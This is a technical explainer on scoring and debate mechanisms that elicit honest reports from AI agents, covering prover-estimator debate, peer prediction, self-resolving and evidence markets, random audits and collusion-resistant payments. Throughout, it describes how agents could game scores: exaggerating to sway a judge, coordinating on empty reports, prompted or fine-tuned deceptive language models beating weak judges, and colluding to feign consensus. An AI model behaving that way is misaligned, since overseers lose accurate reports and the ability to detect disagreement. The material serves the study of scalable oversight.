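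Together these give a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy and the other then chooses its best response. Here the prover leads, because the proof builds the estimator to suit a particular prover. In every such approximate equilibrium, the prover correctly answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions. The theorem assumes that the prover has a stable argument it fully understands for all but a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions. With ε = 0.01, ρ = 4 and three rounds, that allows about four exceptions in 100,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover, so that the prover always trains against something close to a best response. Experiments are still needed to test whether trained models behave as the theorem predicts.

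An earlier version of the paper contained an error in its main theorem. It defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of each subclaim given the answers to others. The corrected version of July 2026 uses marginal probabilities, meaning the probability of each subclaim taken alone. These can be very different. In the hidden flaw example, each of the ten subclaims has a marginal probability of 0.1 of being false, but if the first nine are true, the tenth is certainly false. Stability has to be defined using marginal probabilities because the prover can bet only on the marginal probability of the subclaim it chooses. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who joined the paper for the new version, found and fixed the error.

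### What the protocol leaves unsolved

In comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary of the earlier version, Barnes praised the theory but disputed that it settles the problem of obfuscated arguments. She wrote that the original problem was to distinguish honest arguments that are long and fragile from dishonest ones that look the same, but the protocol rejects both. It rejects a mathematical proof if every step is necessary, even when the prover understands it perfectly. Irving agreed with her.

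Another commenter asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving answered that the two must have the same knowledge and abilities, for example because they are copies of one model and the estimator can read the prover's reasoning. In the soundness proof, the estimator can consult the prover's strategy. If the estimator knows less than the prover, the prover can gain by lying. Suppose a prover has hidden a bug so well that the estimator gives the function a 0.9 chance of being safe. With the stakes in the drug example, the prover expects to earn 0.9/16 by answering "safe" and only 0.1/16 by answering "unsafe". Its answer doesn't affect the later bets, so it can call the function safe and then profit by betting that it isn't.

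### Checking a well-chosen sample

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a protocol that works for the same class of stable arguments without using the estimator's probabilities.

1. The explainer answers the question, splits it into subclaims and states an answer to each. If these don't yield its answer under the agreed rule, it loses.
2. The critic calculates how sensitive the result is to errors in the stated answers. If the sensitivity is above ρ, the explainer loses.
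3. Otherwise, the critic picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated in the previous step, and the debate continues on that subclaim.
4. After d rounds, the judge checks the last subclaim. The explainer wins if its answer matches the judge's.

To calculate the probabilities, the critic gives each subclaim a weight, so that any set of errors that would change the result has a total weight of at least 1. The critic chooses the weights that meet this condition with the smallest sum. That sum is the sensitivity, which mathematicians call fractional block sensitivity, and it equals the smallest ρ for which the argument is ρ-stable. In the drug example, each of the 400 supporting studies gets a weight of 1/100, for a total of 4. If the explainer is lying about the majority, at least 100 of those 400 studies must be wrong, so one drawn at random is wrong with probability at least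 1/4. If the explainer had instead said that 50 of 99 studies supported the drug, one error would change the result, and the sensitivity would be 50. A critic with a sensitivity limit below 50 would reject that argument immediately.

The critic only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, not which subclaim is false, so hiding the flaw doesn't help the explainer. If the explainer's main answer is wrong, a single run exposes the error with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and d = 3 rounds, that bound is 1 in 64, and about 290 runs raise it to 99%. An honest explainer that knows the answers wins every run.

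This guarantee is stronger than that of prover-estimator debate because it applies to each question separately instead of on average, and the critic's strategy doesn't have to suit a particular explainer. Li and colleagues describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both sides. It is fully dominant for the explainer, since honesty wins whatever the critic does, but it is dominant for the critic only with enough repeated runs. A critic that already knew where the flaw was could win in one run, whereas random sampling might need hundreds.

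The simpler protocol gives the judge less information, because the explainer answers yes or no to everything and can't report that it is only 70% sure. The incentive in a single run is also weak, because a wrong answer may still win 63 times out of 64. The calculation in the second step is easy for a majority vote, but in general the critic has to consider every set of errors that could change the result, and the number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of subclaims.

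### A limit on what any protocol can do

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this type can do much better than theirs. Suppose every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, the questions at the bottom are all different, and the only way to learn their answers is to ask the judge. Then being right with probability 1 − ε takes at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d questions, even with an honest critic's help and the whole argument in view. With ρ = 4, d = 3 rounds and 95% reliability, the minimum is 58 questions. Their protocol asks one question per run and needs about 190 runs to catch a wrong answer with the same reliability.

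The proof resembles the search for a hidden flaw. If a questioner asks only m questions, some set of answers at the bottom would always reverse the conclusion, and the probability that the questions touch that set is at most m/ρ^d. A questioner who misses the set can't distinguish a true claim from a false one. When all ten steps are necessary, ρ is 10, and three rounds require about 900 questions for 95% reliability, nearly as many as the 1,000 claims at the bottom.

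A better protocol would have to use something that the proof leaves out. For example, the critic could use its own understanding of the subject to decide where to look, as a mathematician can often tell quickly which of several lemmas is false. Barnes suggested looking for protocols that accept a fragile argument when the debaters could easily have found any flaw in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a proof checker such as Lean to verify the mathematical subclaims, and debate to handle subclaims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

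## Settling the score when the answer is not known

In the code example, a verification tool eventually returns a yes or a no. Many questions have no such tool. No program can determine whether a design will be easy to maintain, and checking a large codebase exhaustively may cost more than the code is worth. The team then has to score the explainer against a substitute for the truth, and the explainer maximizes its expected score by forecasting that substitute.

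### A judge's verdict

The simplest substitute is the judge's decision, with y set to 1 if the judge accepts the claim and 0 otherwise. The Brier score is still strictly proper, but it now rewards the explainer for predicting the judge.

Suppose the explainer thinks a claim is 30% likely to be true, but that the judge is 80% likely to accept it. This would happen if the judge accepted every true claim of this kind and five out of seven false ones.

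| Report | Expected Brier score against the verdict | Expected Brier score against the truth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.54 |

The explainer's best report is 0.8. This is an honest forecast of the verdict, but a team that reads it as the probability that the function is safe will ship code that is probably unsafe.

Scoring the explainer against the judge's verdict does little harm if the team knows the judge's error rates and the explainer can't affect them. Suppose the judge is right 90% of the time on true and false claims alike. If the explainer assigns a claim a 0.3 probability of being true, the probability that the judge accepts it is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. The explainer reports 0.34, and the team can work backward to 0.3.

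But the explainer usually writes the text that the judge reads, so the score rewards it for making the judge's decision predictable, in whichever direction is easier. If a slicker explanation raises the chance of acceptance from 80% to 99%, the explainer's expected score rises from 0.84 to 0.99, even though the code is the same. An explanation that made rejection 99% likely would get the same score.

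### Markets that settle themselves

A better-informed forecaster could replace the judge. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) uses the last forecaster in a market in this role, because that forecaster has seen everyone else's forecasts.

1. Explainers update a shared forecast in turn, as under any market scoring rule, but each reports only once.
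2. After each report, the market closes with a small probability α.
3. When it closes, the final forecast f takes the place of the outcome. Every explainer except the last k receives

f × ln(new/old) + (1 − f) × ln((1 − new)/(1 − old)),

where "old" and "new" are the forecasts before and after its report.

4. The last k explainers receive a flat fee.

This is the logarithmic market payment, averaged as if the claim were true with probability f, the market's final forecast. If an explainer moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.7 and the market ends at 0.9, the explainer earns 0.9 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.3/0.5), or about 0.25.

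The last k explainers receive a flat fee because an explainer can influence those who report soon after it. Suppose A believes 0.7, and the next explainer trusts A's report, adds the result of a test that is right 80% of the time, and closes the market. A expects to earn 0.082 by reporting 0.7 but 0.156 by exaggerating to 0.8, because the exaggeration also raises the final forecast. If ten such tests follow instead of one, A's report has much less influence on the final forecast, and the same exaggeration lowers A's expected payment to about 0.063. The market ends at random so that explainers can't know when they are among the last k and have nothing to gain from accuracy. With k = 10 and α = 1/30, the market averages 30 explainers, and each has a 71% chance of receiving the scored payment.

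Even with ten later tests, A would gain about 0.0002 by reporting 0.71 if its evidence could plausibly have supported that number. Srinivasan and colleagues rule out such small lies by assuming that each explainer has finitely many possible findings and that these lead to beliefs some distance apart. If k is large enough for that distance, honesty is a strict perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

The proof relies on two stronger assumptions. The first is a common prior, meaning that all the explainers start with the same probabilities for the claim and for every finding anyone might make, and all know this. The last explainer can then work out from each forecast what its author had found. The second is conditional independence, meaning that the explainers' findings are independent once the truth is fixed, as in the two 80% tests but not the two modules.

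The number of explainers needed depends heavily on how much each one knows. If each later finding is right 80% of the time, then by the paper's bound 21 of them are enough to keep an explainer's belief within one percentage point of the final forecast it expects. If each is right only 60% of the time, the bound requires 149.

If every explainer repeats the opening forecast, the scored payments are all zero because nobody has improved it, so laziness is less attractive than honesty. A shared error is more dangerous. Suppose one explainer notices that the test suite skips empty inputs, but expects all the later ones to trust the suite. Its own forecast is 0.4, but it expects the market to end at 0.95, so its best report is near 0.95. Adding more language models with the same blind spot doesn't help. If the team has k agents it trusts, it can put them at the end of the market, which also removes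 the need for a random ending.

Some evidence from people supports using a better-informed forecaster as a stand-in for the truth. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, describes a trial by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which 1,284 online participants made ten forecasts. Some received a fixed payment, some were scored against the truth with a proper scoring rule, and some were rewarded for predicting the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. Participants in the last group were significantly more accurate than those with a fixed payment, and only slightly less accurate than those scored against the truth. Lehmann cautions that participants predicting superforecasters probably considered them better informed than themselves. Predicting people of equal skill may not have the same effect.

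### Peer prediction and empty reports

Peer prediction scores agents against their peers rather than against a better-informed forecaster. Simply paying two agents when their answers match discourages them from using special knowledge. In Lehmann's example, someone who recognizes an Iberian lynx in a photograph is better off writing "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

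The version that Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser published in 2005 instead treats each report as a forecast of another agent's report. Suppose A and B each run a test that is right 80% of the time on a function that is equally likely to be sound or broken. If A's test indicates that the function is sound, B's will agree with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. When A says "sound", the team records a forecast of 0.68 that B will say "sound", and rewards A with the forecast's Brier score. If B is honest, A's expected score is 0.78 if it tells the truth and 0.65 if it lies. The team doesn't need to know whether the function is sound, but it needs to know the prior and the accuracy of the tests.

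A and B earn more by never running their tests. If both always say "sound", their reports carry no information, but each gets 0.90 every time and neither gains by changing its strategy alone.

People find such equilibria quickly. In a 2014 experiment that Lehmann summarizes, online workers played a simple peer-prediction game over many rounds and soon coordinated on untruthful reports that paid more. A control group with fixed pay was more truthful. The setup favored fixed pay, because coordination was easy and honesty took no effort. But after reviewing more than 25 mechanisms of this general type, Lehmann concludes that the evidence for them is still too sparse and weak to recommend them. In several supposed tests of one well-known mechanism, the Bayesian Truth Serum, researchers mainly told people that honesty would earn them the most, so the tests measured the effect of that statement.

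### Comparing answers across many claims

Multi-task peer prediction compares answers across several claims so that empty reports score zero on average. The team gives A a point for agreeing with B about the same claim, then subtracts a point if A's answer on a second claim matches B's answer on a third. Agents that always say "sound" match in both comparisons, so the point they gain is always subtracted. Honest agents with the 80% tests agree 68% of the time on the same claim and 50% of the time on different ones, so they average 0.18 points.

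The subtraction removes only agreement that doesn't depend on the claim. Suppose half the functions have names that begin with a letter in the first half of the alphabet. If A and B both said "sound" for exactly those functions, they would earn 0.5 without reading any code.

*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) applies this score to web pages that a language model is about to summarize. The model drafts a summary and splits it into claims, then records whether each page supports, contradicts or doesn't mention each claim. The final summary leaves out pages that score below a threshold, so the reward for honesty is visibility. The claims used to judge a page come from a draft based on other pages, so the page's writer can't choose them.

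The test of the method used a pool of documents for each of 2,399 questions. Each pool had four faithful paraphrases of a reference answer, a very brief correct document, a plausible false one, and a false one with added instructions meant to hijack the summarizer. The table shows the percentage of summaries with the right answer.

| Method | Natural Questions | ClashEval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summarize everything | 25.1 | 15.6 |
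| Keep claims that most documents support | 38.6 | 38.4 |
| Drop documents with low peer-prediction scores | 72.3 | 77.1 |

The improvement is large and costs about seven cents per question. But correct documents outnumbered false ones in every pool, and the guarantee also assumes that a document's peers are informative on average. In another test, Jiang and colleagues added four documents that contradicted every claim. A majority-based score rewarded these four and ranked the hijacking document above honest ones. The multi-task score gave the four nearly zero and kept the honest documents on top. Documents that told the same specific lies would be harder to catch, because their agreement would vary from claim to claim, as honest agreement does.

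### Scoring language models with a weaker model

Those methods need answers in the form of yes or no. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score free text. Several language models, the participants, answer the same question. A separate model, the expert, calculates how probable another participant's answer is, both with and without seeing the answer under evaluation. The payment is

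ln P(other answer, given this answer) − ln P(other answer).

This resembles rewarding an explainer for improving a reader's forecast, except that the reader forecasts another participant's answer instead of the truth. The idea is that a well-informed answer helps predict worse ones, because someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. The expert can also earn a log score for its own probabilities, but this was not necessary in the experiments.

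When agents share a common prior, honest answers and honest probabilities form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher expected payment. Qiu and colleagues also prove an approximate version for agents with different priors. This version requires many participants and experts whose priors come from the same population and don't differ too widely.

The experiments used models with 135 million to 405 billion parameters, and 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas, including mathematics, medicine and law. The participants wrote out their reasoning, typically in 300 to 1,000 words. The scoring never used the correct answers, which served only to check the results.

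For the training test, they first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer with the higher peer-prediction score. The expert had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth of the participant's size. This training recovered most of the lost accuracy and did better than training on grades from a 7-billion-parameter judge model.

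For evaluation, the researchers prompted copies of the same model to be either honest or deceptive, and measured how well the scores separated the two. Peer prediction generally improved as the participants became larger relative to the expert, and still worked when they were more than 100 times its size. A judge model's grades were worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. The researchers suggest that peer prediction improves with the size gap because a weak expert has to rely on what it reads, so a misleading answer lowers its writer's score more, while a strong expert can work out the answer alone and learns little from a participant. They found a similar pattern with a model that had become misleading through ordinary training on human feedback.

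The advantage disappears when a capable judge is available. This table shows the correlation between each score and whether an answer was correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Judge's grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

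Correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low, so how they compare matters more than how large they are. The largest judge did better than peer prediction with any expert, and peer prediction with the largest expert tended to give wrong answers higher scores than right ones.

Results also varied by subject. The correlation between average peer-prediction scores and accuracy was 0.80 across mathematics topics, 0.82 in biology, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. In comparisons between an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models. The expert's relative size didn't fully explain which pairings worked.

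The theorems cover only a participant that lies alone. With four participants, a 7-billion-parameter expert scored deceptive answers higher than honest ones once at least half the participants were deceptive. Scoring is also slower than using a judge, taking 20 to 80 GPU hours for one run with two participants, compared with 10 to 30. Most of the deception came from prompts, and a model that learned to lie to raise this score would be a harder test.

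### Evidence markets

Agreement between answers is still only agreement. The evidence markets of Hossain and colleagues ask traders for items that others can inspect, such as test results, and can use them to settle the question. A trader may submit a forecast, evidence or both, and receives

β(new) × ln(new forecast) − β(old) × ln(old forecast),

using the probabilities that the two forecasts gave to the outcome that occurred. The multiplier β falls as good evidence accumulates. Because the log of a probability is negative, a lower β makes the new score less negative, and the trader who supplied the evidence keeps the difference.

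Suppose the forecast is 0.5 and β is 1. A trader that submits a test result lowering β to 0.8, and leaves the forecast alone, earns 0.2 × 0.693, or 0.139, whatever the outcome. If the forecast were 0.9, a trader that agreed with that forecast would expect to earn only 0.065 for the same evidence. The market thus pays most for evidence when the question is most uncertain, and a trader can earn this money without risking a loss. The sponsor's maximum loss is the same as in an ordinary logarithmic market with the multiplier fixed at the opening β.

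When a source outside the market eventually reveals the truth, a trader does strictly best by reporting their real belief and submitting all their evidence, whatever the other traders do. The model assumes that traders can obtain evidence without effort or expense, and that they can withhold it but can't forge it.

When no outside answer is available, the market closes after K pieces of evidence. The team calculates the share of items that support each possible answer, then draws the winning answer at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(share/τ). The lower the temperature τ, the more the evidence affects the draw. Suppose the question is which of two language models writes better code, the evidence is 100 test problems, and the models solve 70 and 60 of them. At τ = 0.1, the first model wins with probability 0.73. At τ = 1, it wins with probability 0.52.

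The random draw limits what a trader can gain by hiding evidence. A trader that holds 5 of the 100 items can shift the expected probability of either answer by at most 0.25 at τ = 0.1 and at most 0.025 at τ = 1. Hossain and colleagues use this to prove that the designer can make any gain from withholding evidence as small as desired by raising τ. Honesty is therefore approximately optimal, again whatever the other traders do.

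However, this makes the settlement much less informative. At τ = 1, even if the first model solved every problem and the second solved none, the first would win only 73% of the time, so no honest forecast could exceed 0.73. Hossain and colleagues reply that the team can ignore the draw and look at the collected evidence directly. That works for comparing models, where each problem counts equally, but not for the claim that a function never overflows, which a single overflow makes false. If 99 inputs pass and one overflows, the claim would still win the draw 73% of the time.

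Someone must also reject forged, irrelevant or duplicate evidence. Peer prediction is a poor way to do this, because the reviewers may be traders. A trader with an existing bet wants to admit only evidence that supports it, and one that plans to trade later wants to reject all evidence, since admitting it would lower β. The proposal therefore has a language model check each item. Anyone may challenge a decision by putting down a deposit, which they lose if the model checks again and reaches the same decision. The proposal thus relies on a judge's verdict again, and Hossain and colleagues call the model a central point of failure.

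The judge also measures the evidence when the outcome comes from outside. Each item earns credit for how far it moves the judge's belief, and these credits add up, so a trader with evidence on both sides could earn more by alternating between them, as in Grace's scheme for paying an informant.

### Keeping the report out of its own answer key

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) separates two effects a report can have. An explainer's report should influence the team's decision, since that is why the team asked for it, but it should not influence the label, which is the outcome the team scores the explainer against. In the code example, the team may read the explanation before deciding whether to ship, but the label should come from hidden tests, crash logs or a reviewer who never saw the explanation.

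Real settlement processes are rarely this clean. Della Penna measures the remaining contamination by a number ε, the largest gap between the probabilities that the actual label and an uncontaminated one give to any result. For a yes-or-no label, this is the difference in the probability of a yes. Honesty is sure to remain best if

m > D + 2Lε.

Here m is how much more the explainer would expect to earn from honesty than from its best lie if the label were clean, D is what it could gain outside the score by swaying the decision, and L is the difference between the highest and lowest possible payments. The factor of 2 is there because a bad label can lower the honest explainer's expected payment by Lε and raise the liar's by the same amount. In the first example, the verdict was yes 80% of the time for a claim that was 30% likely to be true, so ε is 0.5 and 2Lε is 1. This is the entire range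 of the Brier score, so there is no guarantee.

Higher payments can outweigh D only if m is already greater than 2Lε, because multiplying the payments by c multiplies both m and L by c. Otherwise, they also raise the reward for fooling whoever produces the label.

When the label comes from other advisers, the team can exclude the report of the adviser it is paying. Suppose 21 advisers are each right 80% of the time, and the team acts on the majority view. If it pays everyone for the quality of that shared answer, one adviser's vote almost never changes the result, so lying costs the adviser at most 0.002 of the stake. If the team instead pays each adviser for agreeing with the majority of the other 20, lying costs about 0.60 of the stake. This incentive relies on the others being honest, however, and the scheme has the same uninformative equilibria as any payment for agreement. It also fails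 if one company runs several of the other advisers.

To check for contamination, the team can repeat the settlement with the explainer's report removed or replaced, and see how often the label changes. Such tests can reveal a leak but can't prove that none exists. Adding carefully measured random noise to the label, as in differential privacy, can guarantee an upper limit on ε. Running the same model twice under the names "adviser" and "grader" gives no such guarantee, because the two copies may share biases, and models tend to favor text they recognize as their own.

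### Random audits

Often a reliable check exists but takes too many resources to run on every claim. The team can instead run it on a random sample, in one of two ways.

Della Penna analyzes a mixture, where the label comes from the expensive check with probability a and from the cheap process otherwise. This reduces the contamination to (1 − a)ε, so honesty is best whenever a is greater than

1 − (m − D)/(2Lε).

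Suppose m = 0.3, D = 0.1, L = 1 and ε = 0.2. The team then has to audit just over half its claims, which costs about $50.50 per claim if a judge costs $1 and full verification costs $100. If the team first improves the judge so that ε falls to 0.12, auditing one claim in six is enough, at about $17.50 per claim. If ε falls to 0.1, the team needs hardly any audits.

This formula works when the explainer chooses its report from a short list and every lie lowers its expected score by at least m. It doesn't ensure that exact probabilities are reported honestly, because under a smooth rule a very small lie barely lowers the expected score. In the example with the judge, the explainer's honest report is 0.3, but if it is scored against the truth half the time and the verdict half the time, its best report is 0.55. At an audit rate of 90%, its best report is still 0.35.

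The other way is to score only the claims that the team audits and give a fixed reward, or none, for the rest. Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule remains proper even when verification is unlikely, because the chance of an audit multiplies every expected score by the same number. The explainer then reports exactly 0.3 at any audit rate above zero, and honesty is a dominant strategy again.

A low audit rate weakens the incentive to report honestly, but the team can make up for this with a higher stake. With audit rate a and a Brier score multiplied by b, an explainer that believes 0.7 and reports 0.9 loses a × b × 0.04 on average compared with reporting 0.7. If sounding confident gains it 0.1 elsewhere, a × b must be greater than 2.5 for the honest report to score better overall.

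| Audit rate | Stake must exceed | Cost of checks per claim, at $100 each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 5 | $50 |
| 5% | 50 | $5 |
| 1% | 250 | $1 |

Rare audits with high stakes take less work, but they assume that the explainer responds only to its average reward. They also slow down training. Detecting a lie as small as reporting 0.72 instead of 0.70 takes 8,400 settled claims, so at an audit rate of 5%, the explainer would have to make 168,000 claims.

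The explainer must not be able to affect its chance of an audit unless the payment corrects for it. Suppose the team audits 50% of reports of 0.9 or more and 5% of all others, and pays the Brier score for each claim it audits. An explainer that believes 0.7 expects 0.04 from reporting honestly and 0.375 from reporting 0.9, so it exaggerates to attract an audit. The team can avoid this by using a random number fixed in advance to choose which claims to audit. If it wants to audit confident reports more often, it can instead divide each audited score by the probability of auditing that report. The expected payment is then the ordinary Brier score, whatever the explainer reports.

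### Choosing a settlement method

If a team can reliably check even a small share of its claims, it should usually check a random sample and score the explainer only on that sample. The score then doesn't depend on the explainer's beliefs about other agents, and the team doesn't have to assume a common prior. A less reliable judge can still decide what to ship, as long as its verdict doesn't affect the explainer's score. Random checks are less suitable when the decision to ship determines whether a claim gets checked, for example if the team never tests code it holds back.

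If no reliable check exists, multi-task peer prediction suits a team with many similar claims and several independently informed agents. For long answers from models much stronger than any available judge, the method of Qiu and colleagues is worth trying, especially in technical subjects. Its results vary so much between models that the team should choose the expert by testing candidates on questions with known answers, as Qiu and colleagues recommend.

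A self-resolving market fits a single question, such as the long-term effect of a policy, on which many forecasters have different evidence. It is a poor choice for a dozen copies of one model. Adding even two or three trusted experts at the end may be more useful than adding many more copies, although two or three are too few to satisfy the bound for weak evidence on their own.

An evidence market makes most sense when the team wants the evidence as much as the forecast, and someone can check each item separately. Its guarantee is much stronger when an outside source settles the question, so a team could combine the market with random audits. The team should use the market's own settlement only when counting items for and against is a sensible way to decide the question.

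Scoring against a judge's verdict is reasonable when the team has measured the judge's errors on similar claims and the judge doesn't read the explainer's text. The team should label the explainer's reported probability as the probability that the judge accepts the claim, and use the measured error rates to convert it to a probability that the claim is true before anyone acts on it.

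## Collusion between scored agents

A strictly proper rule makes honesty the best strategy for an explainer that acts alone. Explainers that can make deals with each other may do better by misreporting together, even if evaluators score each one separately and check every claim against the truth.

Chun and Shachter (2011), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, proved that under every strictly proper rule on a yes-or-no question, group members who disagree can all make the same report and raise their total payment whatever the outcome. Chun and Shachter call this arbitrage.

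Suppose explainer A believes 0.5 and explainer B believes 0.9, and the team pays each its Brier score.

| Reports by A and B | Total if the claim holds | Total if it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 and 0.9 (honest) | 0.75 + 0.99 = 1.74 | 0.75 + 0.19 = 0.94 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.91 + 0.91 = 1.82 | 0.51 + 0.51 = 1.02 |

If both explainers report 0.7, their combined score rises by 0.08 whether the claim holds or fails. Neither would do this without a deal, because reporting 0.7 lowers its own expected score by 0.04. But if A gives B 0.12 points when the claim holds, and B gives A 0.28 when it fails, each ends up exactly 0.04 ahead of its honest score. If one owner collects both payments, they don't need these transfers.

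The bowl and its tangents show why this always works. Each honest report corresponds to a line touching the bowl, and the average of two such lines lies strictly below the bowl. The pair can slide the average line straight up until it touches. Its slope doesn't change, so it rises by the same amount at both edges, and the pair gains equally under either outcome. For the Brier score, the raised line touches the bowl at the plain average of the beliefs, and the total gain is the sum of their squared distances from that average. Beliefs of 0.2 and 0.8 therefore offer nine times the gain of 0.4 and 0.6. For the log score, the pair averages the log odds instead, so A and B would both report 0.75, for a total gain of 0.223.

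The explainers don't need to know about the deal. Chun and Shachter describe a web portal that collects forecasts, submits their average on behalf of each forecaster, and pays each forecaster what their own forecast would have earned. The portal makes a sure profit whenever the forecasters disagree, even if its operator knows nothing about the question.

### What the judge loses

If one explainer reports 0.5 and another reports 0.9, the judge can see that one may know something the other doesn't, which is a good reason to ask for their evidence or run another test. If they collude and both report 0.7, the judge can't see the disagreement, and the coalition is, in Chun and Shachter's words, "falsely appearing to reach consensus".

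*Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) adds that the team can no longer give more weight to the explainer it trusts more, or track which one is more accurate. The team also can't infer the explainers' real beliefs, because many deals are profitable. For example, A and B would make a sure gain from any shared report between 0.64 and 0.72.

Under the Brier score, collusion doesn't hurt a judge who uses only the plain average of the reports, since that average is 0.7 either way. But a plain average is often the wrong way to combine forecasts. If the claim started at even odds and A and B have independent evidence, their honest reports combine to a probability of 0.9, while two reports of 0.7 would combine to only 0.84.

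Matching reports don't prove collusion, however. A and B may have read each other's evidence and honestly reached the same view.

### Paying agents relative to each other

The team could fix the total payment so that the group as a whole cannot gain. Under a rule that Marc Kilgour and Yigal Gerchak published in 2004, each agent receives its own score minus the group's average score. The payments always add up to zero, and honesty is still strictly best for an agent acting alone.

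This only stops a coalition that includes all the agents. A smaller coalition can take points from the others. With four agents, A and B still gain 0.04 by both reporting 0.7, and the other two lose 0.04 between them. Chun and Shachter calculate that in a large group, the coalition's expected gain is largest when it includes half the agents.

Market scoring rules have the same weakness if an outsider reports just before each coalition member and doesn't react to the coalition. If B reports right after A, A's forecast cancels out of their combined score. They then can't guarantee a gain, because under a strictly proper rule no forecast scores higher than another for both outcomes.

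### Payments that rule out arbitrage

Chun and Shachter thought it unlikely that any strictly proper payment could prevent arbitrage, but Neyman and Roughgarden found one. With two agents it is simple, because each receives its own score minus the other's, and the total is always zero. With three or more, two agents could use that idea to take points from a third, so the payment needs more terms. For m agents and the Brier score used here, each agent receives

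its own Brier score
− (m − 1)² × the Brier score of the other agents' average report
+ β × the probability that this average gave to what happened.

The number β must be negative or at least 2(m − 1)². Only the first term depends on the agent's own report, so honesty is still strictly best for an agent acting alone.

To see how the first two terms prevent the deal, write e for the gap between one agent's report and the outcome, and E for the sum of these gaps over all the agents. The factor (m − 1)² turns the average gap of the other agents into their total gap, E − e. Apart from a constant, the two terms are then

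(E − e)² − e² = E² − 2Ee.

The agent's own squared gap has canceled out, so a coalition's total payment depends only on the sum of its members' gaps, and therefore only on their average report. Members no longer gain by moving their reports closer together. If the coalition changes its average report, the term with β makes its total payment fall for at least one outcome.

Suppose a third explainer, C, reports 0.6 and β is 8, the smallest positive value allowed for three agents.

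| Reports by A and B | Total for A and B if the claim holds | Total if it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 and 0.9 | 5.20 | 2.00 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 5.20 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 5.84 | 1.44 |
| 1 and 1 | 7.12 | 0.32 |

The drawback is that each agent's reward now depends mostly on the other agents. With 11 agents, an agent's own report can change its reward by at most 1 point, while the other agents' average can change the second term by up to 100. If each agent learns only from its own reward, the extra terms don't change what it learns on average, but they add a lot of noise.

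### Expected arbitrage

The last two rows of the table show a remaining weakness. When both agents report 0.8, the pair gains 0.64 if the claim holds and loses 0.56 if it fails. A, which believes 0.5, expects the pair to gain 0.04, and B expects it to gain 0.52. If both report certainty, A expects the pair to gain 0.12 and B expects 1.56. Neyman and Roughgarden call this expected arbitrage, because every member expects the coalition's total to rise even though no gain is guaranteed. In his dissertation, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman proves that the members can always share such a gain so that each expects to benefit. Each member receives what it would have earned by reporting honestly, plus an equal share of the change in the coalition's total.

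Agents that agree completely can also gain by colluding. If three explainers all give the claim a probability of 0.5, each expects to earn 0.75 more when all three report certainty. In a more extreme example from the dissertation, all the agents are sure that the claim is true and β is slightly below zero. With three agents, each then expects to earn about 3 points more if they all say the claim is certainly false. A β of 8 or more prevents that lie but not the others described here.

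Separate Brier scores don't have this problem. If every agent has the same belief, each one maximizes its expected score by reporting honestly, so no joint lie can raise the expected total. Copies of one model that have read the same evidence will often agree, so a payment designed to prevent arbitrage could give them a reason to collude that separate scores would not.

### Scoring agents in random pairs

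Edwards (2024), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage*, proposes a random draw to close this gap. After all the agents have reported, the team pairs them at random and pays each agent its Brier score minus its partner's. Each pair's payments add up to zero, so partners can't raise their total. In another version, the team arranges the agents in a random ring and compares each one with the agent before it. The random draw is meant to stop agents from planning a joint lie, since they don't know in advance who they will be compared with.

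However, the proof covers only colluders that are placed in the same pair or next to each other in the ring. With four agents, A and B have a 1 in 3 chance of being partners, in which case reporting 0.7 does not change their total. Otherwise each faces an outsider, and together they gain the usual 0.08 whatever the outcome. Averaged over the draw, they gain about 0.053. Each agent's average payment is its own score minus the average score of the others, which is the Kilgour–Gerchak rule multiplied by a constant. Chun and Shachter had already shown that this rule allows arbitrage.

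Random pairing therefore protects against a coalition of all the agents, but not against a smaller one. If all the agents share a belief, they could all report the same false number without reducing their total reward. Edwards points out that this agreement is unstable, because any agent would expect to gain by reporting honestly instead. The proof does not settle Neyman's question of whether any strictly proper payment prevents expected arbitrage by every coalition. Random pairing also adds noise to rewards, since each agent's reward depends on how well its partner does.

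### Zero-sum debate

In a debate between two agents, the only possible coalition is both of them. If the winner gets 1 point and the loser gets −1, their total reward is zero whatever they say, so they can't raise it by colluding. This protects against collusion by debaters that care only about reward.

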